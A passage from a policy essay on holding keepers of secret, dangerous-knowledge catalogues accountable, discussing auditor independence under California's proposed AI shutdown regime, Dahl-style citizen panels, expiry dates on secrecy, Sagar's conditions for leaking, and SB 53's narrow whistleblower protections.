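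But the evaluators still depend on the companies that chose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The experts who advised Newsom want the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies itself. Auditors would also give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These changes would make auditors less dependent on the companies, but a state that ran its own catalogue should not appoint its own auditors, and a court or the legislature would be a better choice.

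Citizen panels come closest to answering Dahl, who suggested in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens might spend a year deliberating on an issue. Letting them all read the catalogue would make a leak far too likely, but a panel could work on invented entries like zip rot. The gatekeeper would decide the same cases, hidden among real ones as in the audit for favouritism, and an auditor would publish how often the two agreed. If the panel would have admitted the chemist in Accra in 15 of 20 cases and the gatekeeper in only 4, the public would know that the gatekeeper valued her safety less than the panel did.

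Expiry dates on secrecy are the least reliable accountability measure for the most dangerous entries, but they are worth having for the rest. As with the smallpox stocks, the default matters, so an entry should become public automatically unless a new panel votes to keep it secret.

### Secrets that nobody logged

All six devices can fail if the keepers never record an entry, just as the American agencies failed to report their projects to Congress. An auditor, for example, can't sample an entry that was never numbered. Sagar concluded that leaks from insiders may be the most effective remaining check, but an uncomfortable one, because the leaker is unelected and may be wrong about the harm or acting on a grudge. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he set strict conditions for leaking. The leaker should have clear evidence of serious wrongdoing, reveal no more than necessary, avoid disproportionate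 danger to the public, and be willing to give her name.

A catalogue makes those conditions harder to meet, because proving that officials wrongly sealed an entry might require revealing it. Reporting the error through a confidential channel would often be safer than going to a newspaper. Tucker wanted such a channel for biodefence scientists, including those in top-secret laboratories, with legal protection for anyone who used it.

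SB 53 provides something similar for AI, but for few people. Its special protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, not a journalist. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Newsom's advisers recommended including contractors and former employees, and legislators can introduce a bill when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.
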